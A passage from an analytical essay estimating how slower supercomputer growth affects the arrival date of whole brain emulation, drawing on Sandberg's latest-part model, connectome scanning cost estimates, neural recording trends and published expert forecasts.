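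There is also slack in the Roadmap's level 4 count, which updates every connection a thousand times a second. A program can instead touch a connection only when a spike crosses it. At seven spikes a second and ten operations each, 10^15 connections need

10^15 × 7 × 10 = 7 × 10^16 operations per second

or about a fourteenth of the Roadmap's 10^18. At CerebroSim's 1.4% of Linpack, a machine of about 5 exaflops could then run level 4 in real time, and the trend reaches that speed in 2029.

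Skipping the silent connections greatly reduces the work, but it also lowers the share of peak, because the work that remains is scattered and processors do scattered work inefficiently. Updating every connection at every step would greatly raise the FLOPS figure by giving the processor long, regular stretches of arithmetic, but nearly all of that arithmetic would be unnecessary. The real-time ratio is therefore a better way to judge a program than the share of peak. The same inefficiency makes the 2029 date optimistic. The Fudan program also handles only the spikes that occur, and its measured speed still points to the late 2030s.

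Small models already run far faster than real time. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of a standard test model of one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 neurons and 300 million connections. It ran 22.7 times faster than real time on four chips from the British company Graphcore. These chips place memory beside each core, so reading data from scattered locations takes no longer than reading it in sequence. The program can also store connection strengths as 16-bit numbers and still give accurate results, which supports the case for low-precision hardware at level 4.

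In the same experiment, the model ran only 15.6 times faster than real time on eight chips, because the extra messages took more time than the extra cores saved. The model needs at least four chips to fit, and at that density 10^15 connections would need about 13 million chips. Schöfmann and colleagues also point out that, across most kinds of machine, the speed records for this model have largely followed hardware improvements, so not all the progress since 2019 comes from better algorithms.

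Chips designed to imitate neurons are another route, and Linpack doesn't measure them. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* describes a machine with over 2 billion artificial neurons and more than 100 billion connections that draws 2,000 watts. Ten thousand of these machines would have the Roadmap's 10^15 connections and draw 20 megawatts, half of what LineShine uses. This estimate ignores the links between the machines. Schöfmann and colleagues add that chips of this type often restrict how neurons behave and how precisely connection strengths can be stored, and an emulation would have to work within those limits.

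More realistic models will use up some of these gains. Wang and Aimone expect that adding learning and the branching shape of neurons will require much more computation, and that simulating the neurons may eventually take more computation than simulating the connections. They also note that many brain disorders develop over weeks or months, so simulations would ideally run much faster than real time. Running ten times faster than real time would add another seven years.

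## Estimating how much of the computer delay reaches the emulation date

All the dates so far are for the computer alone. Sandberg and Bostrom's "earliest year" is the first year in which a project could afford a machine fast enough for a given kind of emulation. The project would also need a sufficiently detailed brain scan and enough knowledge of neurons and synapses to turn the scan into a working model. If either takes longer than the computer, a delay in the computer may not delay the emulation.

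Frontier passed 10^18 FLOPS in 2022, three years after the Roadmap's date for level 4 (spiking neurons). That delay did not postpone emulation, because nobody has yet mapped the wiring of a human brain.

### The last part to arrive sets the date

Sandberg made this the central rule of his 2014 model:

emulation date = latest of (computer date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

The computer date already allows for the project's budget. The part of a computer delay that reaches the emulation date is the difference between the emulation dates the rule gives for the old and new computer dates.

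For level 5, the computer date has moved from 2033 to 2052, a delay of 19 years. Emulation has to wait for computers, neuroscience and scanning. If neuroscience is ready early but scanning takes until 2060, emulation arrives in 2060 with either computer date, so none of the delay reaches it.

If scanning and neuroscience are both ready by 2030, the emulation date moves from 2033 to 2052, the full 19 years of the computer delay. If they are ready in 2045, it moves from 2045 to 2052, a delay of seven years. In general, a year of computer delay postpones emulation only if the scan and the model are already finished.

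A computer delay that leaves the emulation date unchanged still reduces how many emulations can run when the first one arrives. If scanning takes until 2060, the top machine on the old trend could by then run about 20 million level 5 emulations at once, having met the requirement for one 27 years earlier. At the slower rate of 7.2 years per tenfold gain, the top machine of 2060 could run about 13. Sandberg calls this surplus overshoot and measures it as the number of emulations that $1 million can run when the first one arrives. He thought a large overshoot would probably bring abrupt economic change, since many copies, or very fast ones, would be available from the start.

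### Sandberg's simulated futures

Each of Sandberg's simulated futures has its own dates for scanning and neuroscience. Serious work on both starts in the same year, at some point in the thirty years after 2014. Scanning then takes about ten years, like the Human Genome Project, with a standard deviation of ten years. When a draw is negative, he drops the minus sign. The standard deviation for neuroscience is thirty years, because its progress depends on funding, on whether researchers choose methods that suit the brain, and on luck.

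He assumed that the scientific problem has a solution. He also doubted that anyone can estimate how long an open-ended problem will take, because researchers learn what kind of problem it is only when they are well into it.

For the futures in which emulation arrived, the table shows which part arrived last. The rows differ only in how Sandberg modelled computer growth.

| Computer growth | Median arrival | Computer last | Neuroscience last | Scanning last | Computing never sufficient |
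|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, data from Koh and Magee | 2064 | 56% | 35% | 8% | 20% |
| Levels off, data from Nordhaus | 2059 | 32% | 51% | 17% | 51% |
| Plain exponential, Koh and Magee | 2115 | Nearly always | Rarely | Rarely | 0% |

Neuroscience or scanning was usually the last part to be ready when emulation arrived early, and the computer was usually last when it arrived late. This is partly because the assumption that research starts within thirty years limits how late scanning can be, and partly because, in a long tail of futures, computing power only just reaches the requirement before it levels off.

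These percentages also measure how much a computer delay matters. If computers arrive a year late, emulation also arrives a year late in every future where the computer was the last part needed. With the first dataset that is 56% of futures, so a 19-year delay would postpone emulation by at least 10.6 years on average. The average would be higher in practice, because a long delay makes the computer the last part in some futures where it had not been. With the second dataset the minimum is only six years. The choice between two historical records of computer prices therefore matters almost as much as anything Sandberg assumed about brains.

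His scanning assumptions also allow a rough calculation of the effect of moving the computer's arrival from 2033 to 2052. Excluding futures in which somebody had scanned a human brain by 2026, the chance that scanning is ready is about 18% in 2033 and 80% in 2052. On average, a finished scan would wait for the computer for about nine and a half of those 19 years. Emulation would therefore be delayed by about half as much as the computer if scanning were the only other obstacle, and by less if neuroscience must also be ready. The share is lower than in his full model because the computer there usually arrives later than 2033, when the other parts are more likely to be ready.

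### What a scan costs

The best evidence on scanning comes from plans for the mouse. The physician Maximilian Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), a companion essay to the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, summarises what the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 for the wiring diagram, or connectome, of a whole mouse brain:

- $200–300 million for imaging, on 20 electron microscopes running for about five years
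- 500 petabytes of images
- $7–21 billion for people to proofread the result
- up to 17 years for the whole project

Proofreading accounts for most of the cost because tracing software makes mistakes. It splits one neuron into several pieces or merges two neurons into one, and a person has to look through the images to find the error. Proofreading a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, the mouse's 70 million neurons would take about 2.8 billion hours, or 1.4 million people working full time for a year.

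Schons changed his mind about whether all this was feasible after three advances. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to about twenty times its size, so that its connections are visible under ordinary light microscopes. The non-profit E11 Bio labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so neighbouring neurons are easier to tell apart. Google Research's PATHFINDER, a neural network that checks whether a proposed join between two fragments looks like a real neuron, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

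Dividing the Wellcome Trust's figure for proofreading costs by 80 gives $90–260 million. This is consistent with Schons's estimate that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars if software does nearly all the proofreading. He now sees a path to a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million.

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost around $100 billion at present prices, and later ones tens of billions each. For a connectome to cost $1 billion, the price per neuron would have to fall to about one cent, but proofreading a single rodent neuron currently costs around $1,000.

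The cost per neuron in connectomics fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to roughly $100 in recent projects on small animals. That is a tenfold drop about every 17 years, less than half the pace of supercomputers even since 2013. Getting from $1,000 to one cent per neuron takes five tenfold drops, of which PATHFINDER supplies nearly two. At the old pace, the remaining three or so would take about 53 years, until around 2079. A $10 billion budget would bring that forward to about 2062.

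This calculation mixes species, and three breakthroughs in a few years suggest that costs will now fall faster. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* reviews the available techniques and gives a hopeful outlook for the mouse connectome, but treats the human connectome as a more distant goal. Mapping it might require X-ray methods still in development or a very large number of machines working in parallel.

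### What a scan leaves out

The worm *C. elegans* is the clearest case of something other than computing power holding back emulation. It has about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. According to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. The computer date for this animal passed some forty years ago, but there is still no good emulation of it, and faster supercomputers would not have helped.

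Researchers lack data about what the neurons do. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but a model also needs data on how strongly each connection acts and how each neuron responds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most connectomes lack the molecular information that would help fill these gaps. Recordings of living neurons could fill them, but datasets that combine wiring and activity from the same animal are very rare. The best worm recordings cover about half of the animal's neurons, and only when researchers hold the worm still.

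Optical methods can record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, which is 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates that covering the whole brain would take 14 billion readings a second in a mouse and 17.2 trillion in a human. The human figure is 860,000 times the most anyone can record now. Researchers managed about 1,000 readings a second in the 1980s, so the rate has grown tenfold about every nine years. At that pace, recording a whole human brain would become possible around 2080.

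For large brains, Schons expects researchers to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which they can measure in dead tissue. He calls this approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored". The Allen Institute in Seattle also warned in 2026 that even with vastly more computing power, scientists might still have to infer what some neurons do. Anton Arkhipov, an investigator there and a co-author of the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, told GeekWire that making such simulations realistic would need "much more experimental data production and model building work".

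The worm is an imperfect guide to other animals because its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Schons expects a well-validated emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, within three to eight years.

### Forecasts that count more than the computer

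In 2019, *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* described a simulation on the K computer and predicted that exascale machines would be able to run realistic spiking models of the whole brain. That forecast depended on processors and memory, while later forecasts also depend on the biology.

Jun Igarashi of RIKEN attributes the lack of a human brain simulation to both insufficient computing and insufficient brain measurements. His *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* extrapolates trends in both and projects a mouse simulation in about 2034 and a human one probably after 2044.

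His mouse date fits either kind of limit. The top supercomputer reaches the level 5 requirement for a mouse in about 2031, or later if the program runs inefficiently. The wiring diagram is due at about the same time, so speeding up only one of the two would bring the emulation date forward very little. A US National Institutes of Health project aims to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. The neuroscientist Hongkui Zeng, quoted in Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains*, thought a complete mouse connectome achievable "within 5 to 10 years".

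If computing alone set the pace and the load grew with the number of neurons, a human brain simulation would come 22 years after the mouse simulation at the present rate of supercomputer growth, in about 2056. Igarashi's forecast is compatible with that date, but also with a much later one.

Schons puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He describes this as optimistic and conditional on success with a small animal, and says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, built from many people's data. Whole brain emulation in the Roadmap's sense, which copies one particular brain, would come later.

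Neuroscientists as a group are more cautious. For the survey *What are memories made of?* (2025), they gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated each of three species. The median 50% dates were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. The 10% date for a human was 2075. Emulating a worm takes little computing power, so the 2045 date suggests that little of this caution concerns computers.

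The next table applies the latest-part rule to these forecasts, treating each as the year when scanning and neuroscience are both ready. Schons's "late 2040s" counts as 2048. Each entry is the number of years by which slower supercomputers delay the emulation.

| Scanning and neuroscience ready | Level 5 (computer moves from 2033 to 2052) | Level 6 (computer moves from 2044 to 2074) |
|---|---|---|
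| 2030 | 19 | 30 |
| 2048, Schons's optimistic date | 4 | 26 |
| 2068, twenty years later | 0 | 6 |
| 2098, fifty years later | 0 | 0 |
| 2125, the survey's median | 0 | 0 |

At level 5, the slowdown delays emulation by at most a few years, and only on the most optimistic published forecast. At level 6, the delay could be much longer.

### How slower computers can hold up the rest

The rule treats the three dates as independent, as does Sandberg's model, except that scanning and neuroscience share a starting year. But both of these use computers. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that image processing needs "significant computer power and storage", and that their tables include only the computing needed for the emulation itself.

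Scaling the mouse's 500 petabytes up by 1,200 gives about 600 exabytes of storage for a human brain. The Roadmap similarly estimates 1,000 exabytes for a complete set of electron microscope images. It expected $1 million to buy that much storage in 2043, ten years after its supercomputer date for level 5. A project with $1 billion could buy it in about 2029 if, as the Roadmap assumes, memory per dollar keeps growing tenfold every 4.8 years. The project could also reduce the storage it needs by deleting images once software had traced the neurons in them.

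The slowdown in the TOP500 is a poor measure of the delay to brain emulation. A project can split neuron tracing among many separate machines, so tracing depends more on the price of computing than on the speed of the largest computer. It also runs on AI chips. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per dollar of AI supercomputers grows tenfold in about 8.4 years. That is slow, but Sandberg and Bostrom's cautious estimate for ordinary computers was already 6.4 years.

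Trial runs are a stronger reason to doubt that the parts are independent. Neuroscientists learn which details matter by running a model, comparing it with an animal and changing it. The mouse cortex simulation took 32 seconds on nearly all of Fugaku for each second of activity. At that speed, a thousand trials, each simulating an hour of activity, would occupy the machine for more than three and a half years, compared with about six weeks at real-time speed.

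Suppose neuroscientists need 25 years of work with a real-time, level 5 model of a mouse before they can build a human one. On the Roadmap's dates, the mouse model starts in 2022 and neuroscience is ready in 2047. On the revised dates, the model starts in 2031 and neuroscience is ready in 2056. The human-scale computer is ready earlier in both cases (in 2033 and 2052), but the emulation still arrives nine years later on the revised dates because slower computer growth delays the mouse model by nine years.

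How far this applies depends on which animals researchers learn from. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend first working out which biological details matter in worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. Slower supercomputer growth hardly affects that stage, since Schons notes that consumer gaming hardware can already run a simple model of all the neurons in a fly. It starts to matter with the mouse, and by then researchers may have narrower questions and need fewer trials.

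The other objection is about the level of detail. Schons argues that computing speed is no longer the obstacle, but his figures are for the simplest model neurons. He estimates that a mouse brain would need about 20 chips, and a human brain 20,000 chips with roughly 10 exaflops and one to three petabytes of memory. The Roadmap's requirement is a thousand times his 10 exaflops for level 5 and a million times for level 6. Wang and Aimone ask whether the brain's size or its complexity will be the bigger challenge from now on. If it is complexity, the computer could again be the last part to arrive. A program that used LineShine no better than CerebroSim did would reach level 5 in about 2066 and level 6 in about 2087, both well after Schons's optimistic date.

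But more detail would also delay the scan. A level 6 emulation tracks about 100 substances in each of 10^16 compartments, and most present connectomes record very little about molecules. The largest computer delay in the published forecasts is 26 years, at level 6, and it would reach the emulation date in full only if someone had measured all of those substances by 2048, 26 years before the computer is available.
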